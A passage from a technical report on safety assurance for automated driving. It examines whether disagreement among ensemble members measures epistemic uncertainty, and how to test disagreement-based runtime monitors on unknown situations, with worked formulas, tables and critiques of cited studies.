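The number of categories seen twice, f₂, helps distinguish the two roads. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao, which Lee and Böhme use in their search program, estimates the number of unseen categories as about f₁²/(2f₂). For road A this is 37²/36, or 38, which is close to the true figure of 37. For road B, f₂ is zero and the formula gives no finite answer, which suggests that the list may be far from complete. An assessor should therefore ask for both f₁ and f₂, and for a graph of categories found against scenarios recorded, which flattens for road A but keeps climbing for road B.

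There is little evidence on whether real roads are more like A or B. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a heavy-tailed distribution describes the variability of both human and automated driving. This finding concerns extreme versions of familiar behaviour, such as unusually hard braking, and does not show that the distribution of new categories is heavy-tailed too.

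Koopman relies mainly on examples. A person might rest a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, or a construction worker might hold up a stop sign on a loose pole. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, but in the first the car may go once the way is clear, and in the second it must wait until the worker turns the sign. The number of such combinations grows quickly, which makes a heavy tail plausible. He says only that the tail "might be" too heavy for developers to catch enough of it, and he thinks reaching an acceptable remaining risk is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

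He adds that finding a category does not guarantee a fix. He cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. Stopped school buses were a known category by then, so they no longer counted toward the missing mass, but the hazard remained. A developer's estimate can therefore improve without its vehicles becoming safer.

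Robotaxi companies use remote assistants for the surprises that remain. These are people who advise a vehicle when it requests help. The vehicle must first detect that it needs help, and Koopman considers this far from solved because learned systems tend to be over-confident in situations their training did not cover.

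## What an ensemble's disagreement measures

One common proposal is to have a vehicle request help when the members of an ensemble disagree. Developers often report this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, but the label is accurate only under conditions that ordinary training does not meet. Disagreement tends to rise when a feature the models represent takes a value that was absent from the training data. If the models have no feature that captures what is new about an input, there may be nothing to make them disagree.

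### How developers build a deep ensemble

A developer builds a deep ensemble by training several copies of one neural network on the same data. Each copy starts with different random weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and receives the examples in a different random order, so the trained copies differ slightly. The system runs every copy on the same input and averages their outputs. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for measuring uncertainty, uses ten copies in its benchmark.

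An assessor should ask what the developer varied between ensemble members. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) points out that several medical imaging studies use the term "deep ensemble" for models from cross-validation, which are trained on different portions of the data. Those models disagree partly because each was trained without some of the examples. The members of a true deep ensemble all train on the same data, so their disagreement reflects only the randomness of training.

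### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Suppose a classifier labels every object as either a pedestrian or a vehicle, and gives "pedestrian" the probability p. The entropy of this output measures how undecided it is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5. For an ensemble, the entropy of the average prediction splits exactly into two parts:

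Entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

Developers usually call these three quantities total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The disagreement term is the mutual information between the predicted class and the choice of member (Kirsch, 2024, *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*). It measures how much one would learn about the predicted class from knowing which member made the prediction. If all members give the same probabilities, knowing the member adds no information, so disagreement is zero.

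| Members' probability for "pedestrian" | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Half 0, half 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| All 0.99, for an object that is neither | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

The average prediction is 0.5 in both of the first two rows, so only the split distinguishes them. When every member outputs 0.5, the formula attributes the uncertainty to inherent ambiguity in the object, as with a distant shape in fog. When half the members give one answer with certainty and half give the other, it attributes the uncertainty to gaps in what the models have learned, which more training data might fill.

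The third row shows the dangerous case. The object might be a kangaroo, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1, so the network cannot output "neither". Every member gives "pedestrian" a much higher probability than "vehicle", so there is almost no uncertainty of either kind, and a monitor that checks both would not raise an alarm.

For a predicted number, such as a distance, developers use variance instead of entropy. Each member predicts a mean and a variance. The average of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty.

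### Cheaper substitutes for an ensemble

An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computing to train and run as one, so developers often try to get a spread of outputs from a single network. In Monte Carlo dropout, the system runs the same input through the network many times, switching off a different random selection of its units each time. Test-time augmentation runs the network on slightly changed copies of the input, such as a flipped image. The Laplace approximation estimates how far the trained weights could move without fitting the data much worse, and draws alternative sets of weights from that range. The entropy of one network's output takes the least computing to obtain, but it doesn't measure disagreement.

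These methods can give very different answers. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues trained classifiers on 1% of a standard set of handwritten digits. The disagreement term averaged 0.017 for a ten-member deep ensemble and 0.766 for the Laplace approximation. On a set of small colour photographs, also using 1% of the data, the scores were close, at 0.232 for the ensemble and 0.214 for the Laplace approximation. An epistemic uncertainty of 0.2 therefore means little unless the developer also states the method and the data, and an alarm threshold chosen for one method may be useless for another.

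### The linear case

In a simple enough model, we can calculate exactly what disagreement measures. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, does this for a linear model, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ...

The model has more features than training examples, and the examples contain no noise. Each member's starting weights are random, with mean zero and standard deviation *a*.

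Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error. In a linear model, each example changes the weights only along the direction of its own input, so an example whose second feature is zero never changes the second weight. The total adjustment is therefore a sum of multiples of the training inputs. The set of all such sums is called the span of those inputs. Any part of the starting weights at right angles to the span keeps its random value however long training lasts.

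Now split a new input x into a part inside the span and a part outside it. The training data fix what every member predicts for the part inside, so the members can differ only on the part outside, where they still use their starting weights. These weights are independent and each has a variance of a², which gives:

Disagreement at x = a² × (length of the part of x outside the span)²

Disagreement here means the variance of the members' predictions.

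For example, suppose a model predicts how hard a car should brake from its closing speed, x₁, and the depth of snow on the road, x₂, in arbitrary units. The developer has data only from clear roads, say one example with the input (1, 0) and the correct answer 2. Training sets the weight w₁ to 2 in every member of the ensemble and never changes w₂.

For the snowy input (1, 2), a member predicts 2 + 2w₂. Four members that started with w₂ at 0.6, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5 would predict 3.2, 2.2, 1.6 and 1.0. With a = 0.5, the formula gives a variance of 0.25 × 2² = 1.

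| Situation | Input | Part outside the span | Disagreement, with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, as in training | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Clear road, ten times the closing speed | (10, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Snow | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | 1 |
| Black ice, which neither feature records | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Snow is a case of what this report calls epistemic uncertainty. The model has a feature for snow but has never learned what weight to give it, so the members disagree. Black ice is a case of ontological uncertainty. The input is identical to the one from training, so every member predicts 2, however hard the car should brake, and adding more members would not change this.

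The high-speed row shows that disagreement can also fail to reveal an error involving a quantity the models represent. Every member computes braking as proportional to closing speed, so they all extrapolate in the same way. If the correct braking rises with the square of the speed, they all make the same error. Similarly, adding one snowy example to the training data would give every member the same w₂ and reduce disagreement to zero for every input, including snow a hundred times as deep.

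The size of the disagreement depends on a, which the developer chooses for reasons unrelated to snow. Suppose the true weights come from a distribution with standard deviation τ. The correct variance at x is then τ² times the squared length, so the ensemble's variance is (a/τ)² times the correct one. If a is 0.1 and τ is 1, the ensemble's variance is a hundredth of what it should be. Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 features and 20 training examples. The measured disagreement differed from the formula by a median of 1.9%, and it matched the correct variance only when a equalled τ.

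Disagreement among neural networks is harder to predict because they learn their own features from raw data. A camera image of black ice may differ from one of a dry road in a few pixels. The ensemble's members may respond differently to those pixels, or they may all have learned to ignore them. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that neither an ensemble nor Monte Carlo dropout explicitly compares a new input with the training inputs. A developer therefore has to test whether disagreement rises for unfamiliar inputs.

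### Why larger models disagree less

The size of the network also affects disagreement. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied ensembles of random-feature models, which resemble neural networks in which only the last layer learns. Each member has its own random features, enough to fit the training data perfectly. They proved, under mild assumptions, that the average of infinitely many such members gives the same predictions as one infinitely wide model.

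The variance among members is therefore the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and the infinitely wide model's prediction. Disagreement measures how much a prediction would change if the developer used a much bigger model. A big change may well coincide with a lack of data, but disagreement doesn't measure that lack.

Dern and colleagues also found that if the features follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, disagreement is proportional to the uncertainty that Bayesian inference would give for the same problem. This special case favours ensembles, because Bayesian inference is a natural standard for epistemic uncertainty. It starts with a probability for every possible model and updates these probabilities as data arrive. But disagreement is also proportional to 1 / (D − N − 1), where N is the number of training examples and D is the number of features in each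 member. With 6 examples, increasing D from 200 to 2,000 reduces this factor from 1/193 to 1/1,993, so the larger models disagree about a tenth as much even though the developer has no more data. With a more realistic type of feature, disagreement was not even proportional to Bayesian uncertainty in their experiments.

Kirsch observed a similar decline in real networks and suggests that a large network itself behaves like an ensemble. Averaging hides disagreement between networks. Suppose that half of a large number of networks output 0 for some image and half output 1, so their outputs have a standard deviation of 0.5. If a developer averages the outputs in random groups of 12, most averages are near 0.5 and their standard deviation is only about 0.14. The individual networks still disagree as much as before, but comparing the groups no longer shows it.

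Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. He compared groupings that ranged from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, they disagreed less about the house numbers, and their disagreement became somewhat worse at distinguishing house numbers from familiar images. The loss looked modest, but he considers it large enough to separate a leading method from a basic one.

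Kirsch found the same pattern when he widened single networks. In ten-member ensembles trained on handwritten digits, disagreement fell as width increased, for both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same. Pictures of clothing still tended to produce more disagreement than digits, and the ensembles became slightly better at telling the two apart. However, Kirsch cites other researchers who trained similar networks on CIFAR-10 and found that detection became significantly worse with width.

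He then looked for hidden disagreement inside one wide network by extracting ten overlapping parts of it, each trained to work alone and to differ from the others. The ten parts recovered most of the disagreement of a real ensemble of the same width. He acknowledges that this fits his explanation but doesn't prove it.

This matters for certification mainly when the software is updated. If a developer replaces the networks with larger ones, disagreement could fall below the alarm threshold on inputs that used to trigger an alarm. Lower average disagreement after an update is not evidence that the system's predictions are more reliable, so the developer should set and test the threshold again.

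### How much disagreement adds to a single network's doubt

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether disagreement indicates unfamiliarity better than one network's own uncertainty does. It used ten ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. It compared familiar test images with shifted ones, which were collected later by other people, came from a different source, or had artificial blur or fog.

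On average, disagreement was higher for the shifted images. But the individual networks were also less certain about them, so Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain. The two groups then produced nearly the same disagreement. The remaining differences were only a few percentage points, not statistically significant, or both. In a small example, exact Bayesian inference gave a higher variance for unfamiliar inputs after the same adjustment, so the problem seems to be with deep ensembles and not with measuring spread in general.

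They also found, as Dern and colleagues later did in theory, that disagreement is closely related to the benefit of a bigger model. The link comes from the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer:

Average Brier score of the members − Brier score of their average = variance of the members

For example, if one member gives the right class a probability of 1 and another gives it 0, their Brier scores are 0 and 2, which average 1. Their averaged prediction gives each class 0.5 and scores 0.5. The reduction of 0.5 equals the variance of the members' predictions, summed over the two classes. But if both members give the wrong class a probability of 0.99, each scores 1.96, and so does their averaged prediction. The reduction and the variance are then both zero, although the error is close to the maximum of 2. Disagreement therefore measures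 how much error averaging removes, not how much remains.

For each image, Abe and colleagues measured how much an ensemble of four small networks improved on one small network, and how much a single large network did. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 across familiar images and 0.76 across shifted ones. Ensembles also performed no better on shifted images than single networks that were equally accurate on familiar images. The same was true of ensembles that mixed network designs and of Monte Carlo dropout.

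These results weaken any claim that disagreement is especially suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. They are less informative about unknown objects, because the shifted photographs showed the same kinds of object as the training data. Kirsch's house numbers are a closer test because they belonged to none of the ten classes. Disagreement did help to identify them, so a new object can make the members disagree if it affects features they have learned. Trials of complete monitors are needed to show how well this works in gridworlds and in driving.

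### Errors that all members share

Members that make the same mistake do not disagree about it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- the type of model may be unable to represent the truth
- training may pull every model away from the truth in the same direction
- a different sample of data would have given a different model
- different starting weights or a different order of examples would have given a different model
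- the conditions in use may differ from those in training

They argue that a standard deep ensemble captures only the variation from starting weights and the order of examples.

They demonstrate the problem with an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data have little noise, and is smooth on the right, where they have a lot. The networks' training discourages complicated curves, so every member smooths over the oscillations in much the same way. Disagreement on the left is therefore low even though the predictions are wrong. The aleatoric estimate there is high, because each member learns how large its errors usually are and treats them as noise. For instance, the true noise variance at one point on the left is 0.0016, but if every member missed the curve by 0.5 there, each would learn a variance of about 0.0016 + 0.5², or 0.25. A developer who trusted estimates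 like these would conclude that the road is unpredictable and more data would not help, when a better model would remove nearly all of the error.

*JUCAL* (2026) proposes a way to calibrate both kinds of estimate. It replies to similar criticism that the inconsistency disappears if developers choose sufficiently expressive models. This is a fair answer for errors that arise because a model is too simple, but Jiménez and colleagues already grant that large networks can represent almost any function. Their argument rests mainly on errors from limited data and the training method. More expressive models are usually larger, and Kirsch's results suggest that larger models disagree less. Their errors might shrink too, but the developer would have to show that the errors shrink at least as fast as the disagreement.

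*Can we trust our models?* (2026) agrees that the spread of a well-calibrated model's predictions cannot include systematic error, but argues that users can still trust such a model locally, where its stated epistemic uncertainty is correct. But a developer needs data to show that a model is well calibrated, and has none for a scenario nobody has identified.

In some ensembles, the networks hardly disagree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks that process connected data, such as readings from linked sensors. In classification, disagreement rarely exceeded 10% of its maximum. When conditions shifted and errors grew, using an ensemble improved the accuracy of the predicted probabilities by less than 3%. The paper's explanation is that these networks learn very similar functions whatever weights they start with.

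Disagreement can vanish even when every member's uncertainty is justified. Suppose each member of an ensemble has to predict whether drivers in a particular town will stop at a flashing amber light. In half of all towns 90% of drivers stop, and in the other half only 10% do. The data from this town include no flashing lights, so they cannot show which kind of town it is. After training on many towns, every member learns that the best prediction is a 50% chance of stopping. The members therefore agree, and the formula attributes all the uncertainty to chance, although watching drivers at the light for an hour would remove much of it.

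Young proved that this happens and measured it in a mathematically equivalent problem. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), but disagreement in ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats at the end. The result applies to models trained across many related tasks. Young considers the linear case a closer guide to an ordinary deep ensemble, which is trained once on one data set.

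The example also shows why "reducible with more data" is too vague a definition of epistemic uncertainty. Young divides reducible uncertainty into the part that more data of the same kind would remove and the part that only data from a different source would remove. A million more hours of driving on streets without flashing lights would not help in this town. So when a developer promises that epistemic uncertainty will fall as the fleet drives more miles, an assessor should ask where the fleet will drive them.

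### Tests of whether the two uncertainties can be separated

Real data do not come with a correct value for epistemic uncertainty, so researchers usually test estimates indirectly, for instance by checking whether the estimates can be used to detect unfamiliar images. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) made a direct test possible by keeping the inputs from 13 real data sets and generating the outputs from known distributions. They could then calculate which functions remained plausible given the data, and what the correct uncertainty was.

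They define epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the plausible functions' values at an input plus the squared distance between their average and the model's prediction. Suppose the plausible values are 4, 5 and 6, all equally likely, and every member of an ensemble predicts 8. The variance is 0.67, and the average of 5 is 3 away from the prediction. The ensemble's disagreement is zero, but the epistemic uncertainty is 0.67 + 3² = 9.67.

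Wizgall and colleagues compared 17 methods with the correct values. Most followed the spread more closely than the full quantity, and so missed the models' systematic error. The two that came closest use Gaussian processes, models whose uncertainty typically grows with distance from the training inputs. That may explain their advantage, since a deep ensemble doesn't measure this distance. But a Gaussian process can measure distance only in the features it receives, so it would do no better with the black ice. The ranking might also be different for camera images, since the data were tables of numbers.

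Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *VALUES*, tested whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be separated in image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. They first used artificial scenes of spheres and cubes, blurring the spheres' edges to create aleatoric uncertainty and changing the objects' colour, shape or position after training to create epistemic uncertainty. They then used lung scans and street scenes. For the street scenes, they trained networks on video game images with some labels randomly changed, and used photographs of real streets as the unfamiliar data. They could separate the two kinds of uncertainty in the artificial scenes, but this result did not necessarily carry over to the real data.

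Wimmer and colleagues created uncertainty by giving wrong labels to between 1% and 75% of the examples in an artificial data set. They expected disagreement to rise somewhat, because the wrong labels made the boundaries between classes harder to learn. It rose slightly in a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, but stayed close to zero in an ensemble of small neural networks at every noise level.

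Better separation seems possible if developers train for it. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes networks that estimate the two with separate sets of weights. The epistemic weights learn from the model's prediction errors, and the aleatoric weights learn from ambiguity in the labels, such as differences between the people who assigned them. On five benchmarks, this substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates without making the predictions less accurate. But the epistemic estimate learns from errors on examples the developer already has. It may generalise to new situations, though the benchmarks were not designed to test it on situations the model cannot represent.

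Separation may also matter less than it appears to. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that the measure theory recommends for a task often doesn't perform best, and that the best choice can depend strongly on the data and the model. A developer who wants a monitor should therefore choose a score by how well it predicts the system's errors, regardless of what the score is called.

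### Where disagreement is useful

Ensembles do well by that standard. Kahl and colleagues compared methods on five tasks, including detecting unfamiliar images and finding poor segmentations, and ensembles were the most robust overall. Test-time augmentation was often an alternative that needed less compute. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the variance among ensemble members followed prediction errors, while a separate estimate of ambiguity did not. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), which proposes a competing method, still describes deep ensembles as a strong baseline. Abe and colleagues recommend them as a simple and reliable way to improve a network's accuracy and its probabilities.

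Disagreement can be useful for monitoring even if it does not equal epistemic uncertainty, as long as the inputs with the most disagreement also have the largest errors. The arbitrary scale in the linear case therefore matters less for a monitor. Doubling *a* multiplies every disagreement by four but leaves the order of the inputs unchanged, so a developer can correct for the scale by choosing the threshold from test data.

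Away from the training data, however, higher disagreement may no longer go with larger errors. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) examines an ensemble of five networks that predict what will happen after a machine acts. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 (1 would be a perfect match) when the actions came from the kind of behaviour the networks had trained on, but only 0.027, or almost no relationship, when the actions were random. Adding a score for how close the situation was to the training data improved the overall ranking. Developers of monitors would benefit from adding a similar score, because an ensemble doesn't compare new situations with its training data.

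Young cites earlier work showing that an ensemble can reproduce Bayesian inference if the developer draws the starting weights from a distribution that represents prior beliefs and trains each member so that it stays anchored to its own starting point. In the linear case, this means setting a equal to τ. Disagreement about the snow then equals the correct epistemic uncertainty, so the developer can defend the number as well as the ranking. This depends on choosing a realistic distribution of starting weights, which is difficult for a network with millions of weights.

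Anchoring does not help with the black ice. Even perfect Bayesian inference covers only the possibilities the developer has included, and a model with weights only for speed and snow cannot represent uncertainty about the effect of ice.

### What agreement and disagreement can mean

An ensemble's output shows whether its members agree, but not whether the model represents the situation. An assessor has to establish that separately, from the system's features and classes and from what the vehicle encounters on the road.

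| | The model represents the situation | The model does not represent the situation |
|---|---|---|
| **Members disagree** | The training data probably left something open, as with the snow. More data of the right kind should help. | The new element happens to affect features that the members use differently, as with the house numbers. The alarm is useful but does not identify what is missing. |
| **Members agree** | The prediction may be sound, or the members may share an error, as with the oscillating curve. If all are undecided, the cause may be chance or a lack of the right data. | The members may all be confidently wrong, as with the kangaroo or the black ice. The ensemble gives no warning. |

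An ensemble might have detected one of the software's errors in the Tempe crash and missed another. Uber's software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg, so the members of an ensemble might well have disagreed about whether she was a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, which could have triggered a useful alarm. But if every member had the same list of possible goals, and crossing the road was not on it, none of them could have predicted that this was her goal, and they would not have disagreed about it.

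## How to test a disagreement monitor on unknown situations

Developers need experiments to find out whether an ensemble's members disagree when something unfamiliar appears. These experiments test a monitor, a component that checks the system's outputs during operation and raises an alarm when one appears unreliable. After an alarm, the system switches to a fallback, a safer behaviour such as slowing down or stopping. A disagreement monitor raises its alarm when the members' outputs differ by more than a chosen threshold. It can miss a dangerous situation or raise a false alarm in a safe one. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so a developer who reports only one of these error rates shows very little about how well the monitor works.

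Testers cannot test a monitor on situations that nobody knows, so they withhold something from the system during training, present it afterwards and check whether the monitor reacts. How useful the result is depends on what they withhold and on how much their knowledge of it has influenced the monitor.

### A new obstacle in a gridworld

A gridworld is a simulated board on which a program, called an agent, moves from cell to cell towards a goal. Researchers use gridworlds to study reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A trained agent picks an action in every situation, even one unlike any in its training, so the action alone doesn't show that a situation is unfamiliar.

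Eilers, Schmoeller da Roza and Roscher proposed a disagreement monitor for such agents in *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation with overlapping alternative Predictions* (2022). In their 2023 study of safety assurance, Eilers and colleagues measured how many collisions the monitor could prevent. They trained each agent for 1 million steps on a 10-by-10 board with ten obstacles in random positions. For the heatmaps, they then placed a line of familiar obstacles in the middle of the board, put the goal at the end of the line, and added one obstacle of a type that no agent had met in training.

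Many agents calculate a Q-value for each action, an estimate of the total future reward from taking it. If a developer can read the Q-values, their variance across the ensemble is a natural measure of disagreement. Eilers and colleagues wanted a measure that also works when the Q-values are inaccessible, for example because the agents are sealed components that output only an action. Actions such as "up" and "left" can't be averaged, so their measure, the action count variance, is calculated by counting how many agents choose each action and taking the variance of those counts.

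Suppose there are ten agents and four actions. The average count is always 10/4 = 2.5. If all ten agents choose "up", the variance is

[(10 − 2.5)² + 3 × (0 − 2.5)²] / 4 = (56.25 + 18.75) / 4 = 18.75

| Votes for up, down, left, right | Action count variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 18.75 | Complete agreement |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | 6.25 | An even split between two actions |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.25 | Almost no agreement |

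Unlike most measures of disagreement, the variance in the counts is high when the agents agree, so the monitor raises an alarm when the variance falls below a threshold. The variance also depends on the number of agents (twenty in complete agreement would score 75), so an assessor can't interpret a threshold without knowing how many voted. Eilers and colleagues don't state how many they used.

### Why good alternatives look like uncertainty

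If the goal is three cells up and three cells to the right, an agent can move up or right first and arrive just as quickly. Well-trained agents may then split five to five, which lowers the variance to 6.25 even though nothing is wrong. Eilers and colleagues drew heatmaps that coloured each cell by the variance for an agent standing there. Even without the new obstacle, the maps showed apparent uncertainty along the diagonals to the goal and at one end of the obstacle line, where agents could go round either side. These cells were no more dangerous than the others. A car that could safely pull into either of two gaps would cause the same problem.

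To correct for this, the monitor compares the actual board with a copy in which a familiar obstacle replaces the new one. It subtracts the variance on the actual board from the variance on the copy and raises an alarm if the difference is large. The table continues the example of ten agents.

| Situation | Votes with familiar obstacle | Votes with new obstacle | Variance with new obstacle | Difference |
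|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good routes, no confusion | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 6.25 | 0 |
| One good route, some confusion | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| Two good routes, severe confusion | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.25 | 6 |
| All agents avoid the familiar obstacle but hit the new one | 0, 0, 10, 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 18.75 | 0 |

The basic monitor cannot distinguish the first two rows, because the variance with the new obstacle is 6.25 in both. The difference separates them clearly, which is the purpose of the correction.

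The other two rows show its limits. When two routes are equally good, the difference cannot exceed 6.25, so a threshold of 8 would catch the second row but miss the third, where the agents are more confused. In the last row, the agents unanimously choose a different action when the obstacle is new, and that action leads to a collision. The difference is still zero because the correction compares only how concentrated the votes are, not which action they are for. Comparing the chosen actions as well would have caught this case.

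The corrected heatmap marked the area around a new obstacle in the middle of the board, though Eilers and colleagues call the signal "not totally sharp".

### Misses and false alarms

Eilers and colleagues then put the new obstacle and the agent in every possible position and calculated average error rates. They counted a miss when the agent was on a collision course with the obstacle and the monitor raised no alarm, and a false alarm when the monitor raised an alarm outside a box drawn around the obstacle.

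| | No monitor | Basic monitor | Corrected monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a miss | 0.04161 | 0.00386 | 0.00245 |
| Probability of a false alarm | None | 11.49% | 11.22% |

They adjusted the two monitors to have nearly equal false alarm rates so their misses could be compared. The basic monitor had 1.6 times as many misses as the corrected one (0.00386 / 0.00245), and the agents without a monitor had 17 times as many. The paper gives these ratios as about 1.75 and 20, which are higher than its own figures support. Counting votes produced most of the benefit, since the basic monitor alone reduced misses by a factor of nearly 11.

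The adjustments make the results look somewhat better than they would on an obstacle that wasn't used to choose the settings. Eilers and colleagues varied the alarm threshold, the size of the box, the share of agents that had to be heading for a collision, and whether to replace the new obstacle with a familiar one or with an empty cell. They don't describe checking the chosen settings on a second type of obstacle. The size of the box matters in particular because enlarging it turns some false alarms into correct ones.

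They also imagine a safety target of fewer than 3 misses per 1,000. The basic monitor fails it with 3.86 and the corrected one passes with 2.45. This fairly illustrates how a developer might improve a system in stages, but in a real application the assessor would need to know that the developer set the target before seeing the results.

A false alarm rate of 11% would be a serious nuisance. An agent crossing the board between opposite corners makes 18 moves, so it would trigger about two false alarms per trip. The rate in ordinary operation could differ, because every board in this experiment contained a new obstacle. Eilers and colleagues list reducing false alarms as future work.

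### Does the monitor indicate ontological uncertainty?

Eilers and colleagues conclude that the corrected monitor can act as an external observer that indicates ontological uncertainty. The experiment doesn't support this, mainly because the correction needs information that is missing in an unknown scenario. To build the familiar copy of the board, someone has to know which object is new and where it is, and the experimenters knew this only because they had put it there. A vehicle that could identify the new object could slow down for it without counting votes. Eilers and colleagues leave finding a suitable familiar counterpart to future work. This objection doesn't apply to the basic monitor, which needs only the votes.

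The obstacle was also unknown in a limited sense. It was a new type of object, but it occupied a cell as other obstacles do, and it changed what the agents observed, since otherwise their votes would have been the same with and without it. It therefore resembles the snow in the previous section more than the black ice, because the model could register the snow but had never learned about it. A gridworld version of black ice would be a slippery cell that looks empty. The agents would vote as they do for any empty cell, and neither monitor would raise an alarm.

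The figures for misses also depend on the assumption that every alarm prevents the collision because the agent takes another route, but no fallback is perfect. If the other route failed after 5% of the justified alarms, the corrected monitor's probability of a collision would rise from 0.00245 to about 0.0044, which is worse than the basic monitor with a perfect fallback. A developer might therefore gain more from improving the fallback than from refining the monitor.

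Eilers and colleagues leave open whether they considered all possible scenarios and whether the evidence is rigorous enough for certification. They write that this "needs further investigation on more realistic applications". The study is best read as showing that vote counting can reveal one new object on a small board. It tested only one kind of novelty, so it cannot show how many other kinds the monitor would miss.

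### Withholding whole categories

A more demanding test completely withholds many categories. If a developer removes only some of the photographs of cyclists, the test measures how well the system recognises cyclists. To make cyclists unknown, the developer has to remove every cyclist from the ensemble's training data, including those in the background of other scenes, and from the data used to train any network it bought in. Withholding 12 categories one at a time from a ten-member ensemble means training 120 networks. Withholding all 12 at once requires only ten, but the resulting system is trained on 12 fewer categories than the one the developer wants to sell, so its monitor may behave differently.

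The categories should include behaviour as well as objects. A test of strange objects on the road would not have exposed the missing goal in Tempe. A developer could withhold every recording of a midblock crossing from training, then check whether the monitor reacts to one.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic sign detector to show that inputs can also be unfamiliar for different reasons. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD) of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples. A third sign may have plenty of examples, but the model may still have failed to learn it because of the developer's training method. A monitor that reliably flags the Chinese sign might miss the third one, because every member could have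 the same gap. A good test therefore includes all three kinds of sign and gives the assessor separate results for each.

If the monitor's developer also chooses the categories, they may favour kinds of novelty that the monitor handles well, even unintentionally. An assessor could choose the categories instead and reveal them only after the developer has submitted the finished monitor.

### Fixing the threshold and measuring the warning time

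In the test, the developer should choose the monitor's threshold without using examples of unknown situations, because none will be available for the ones the system meets on the road. The developer decides how many false alarms are tolerable, finds the threshold that produces this rate in ordinary driving, and writes it down before anyone runs the monitor on the withheld categories. The tolerable rate per check has to be low because a monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check gives 36 alarms an hour, or fewer separate alarms if they come in bursts.

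If the developer changes the threshold after seeing the results, the withheld categories have become known, and the next test needs different ones.

An alarm also has to come early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), needs half a second to react to an alarm, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It covers 6.9 metres before braking and 16.1 metres while braking, or 23 metres in total. At its original speed it would cover that distance in about 1.7 seconds, so an alarm raised with less time than that before impact cannot prevent a collision with something stationary ahead. Uber's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. A test that checks only whether the monitor raised an alarm at some point would have counted that as a success.

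Testers should therefore report the share of situations in which the alarm came in time, and let the fallback act in at least some tests. This also gives the data needed to work out how the monitor affects accident rates.

### Counting types instead of frames

A recording of one unfamiliar object may contain hundreds of video frames, and a monitor that reacts to the first frame will usually react to the rest. Suppose a developer withholds 12 types of object or behaviour, with 1,000 frames of each, and the monitor detects all 12,000 frames. An assessor who wrongly treats the frames as independent samples of novelty would use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit of 0.025% on the share the monitor would miss, even though the test contained only 12 types.

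The assessor should first decide what counts as detecting a type, for example a timely alarm in at least 95% of encounters with it. The frames and recordings help to settle that for each type. If the monitor misses a share q of all unknown types, the chance that it detects 12 randomly chosen ones is (1 − q)¹². Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 0.22

A monitor that catches all 12 types in the test could still miss as many as 22% of all types. If it misses one of the 12, that limit rises to about 34%.

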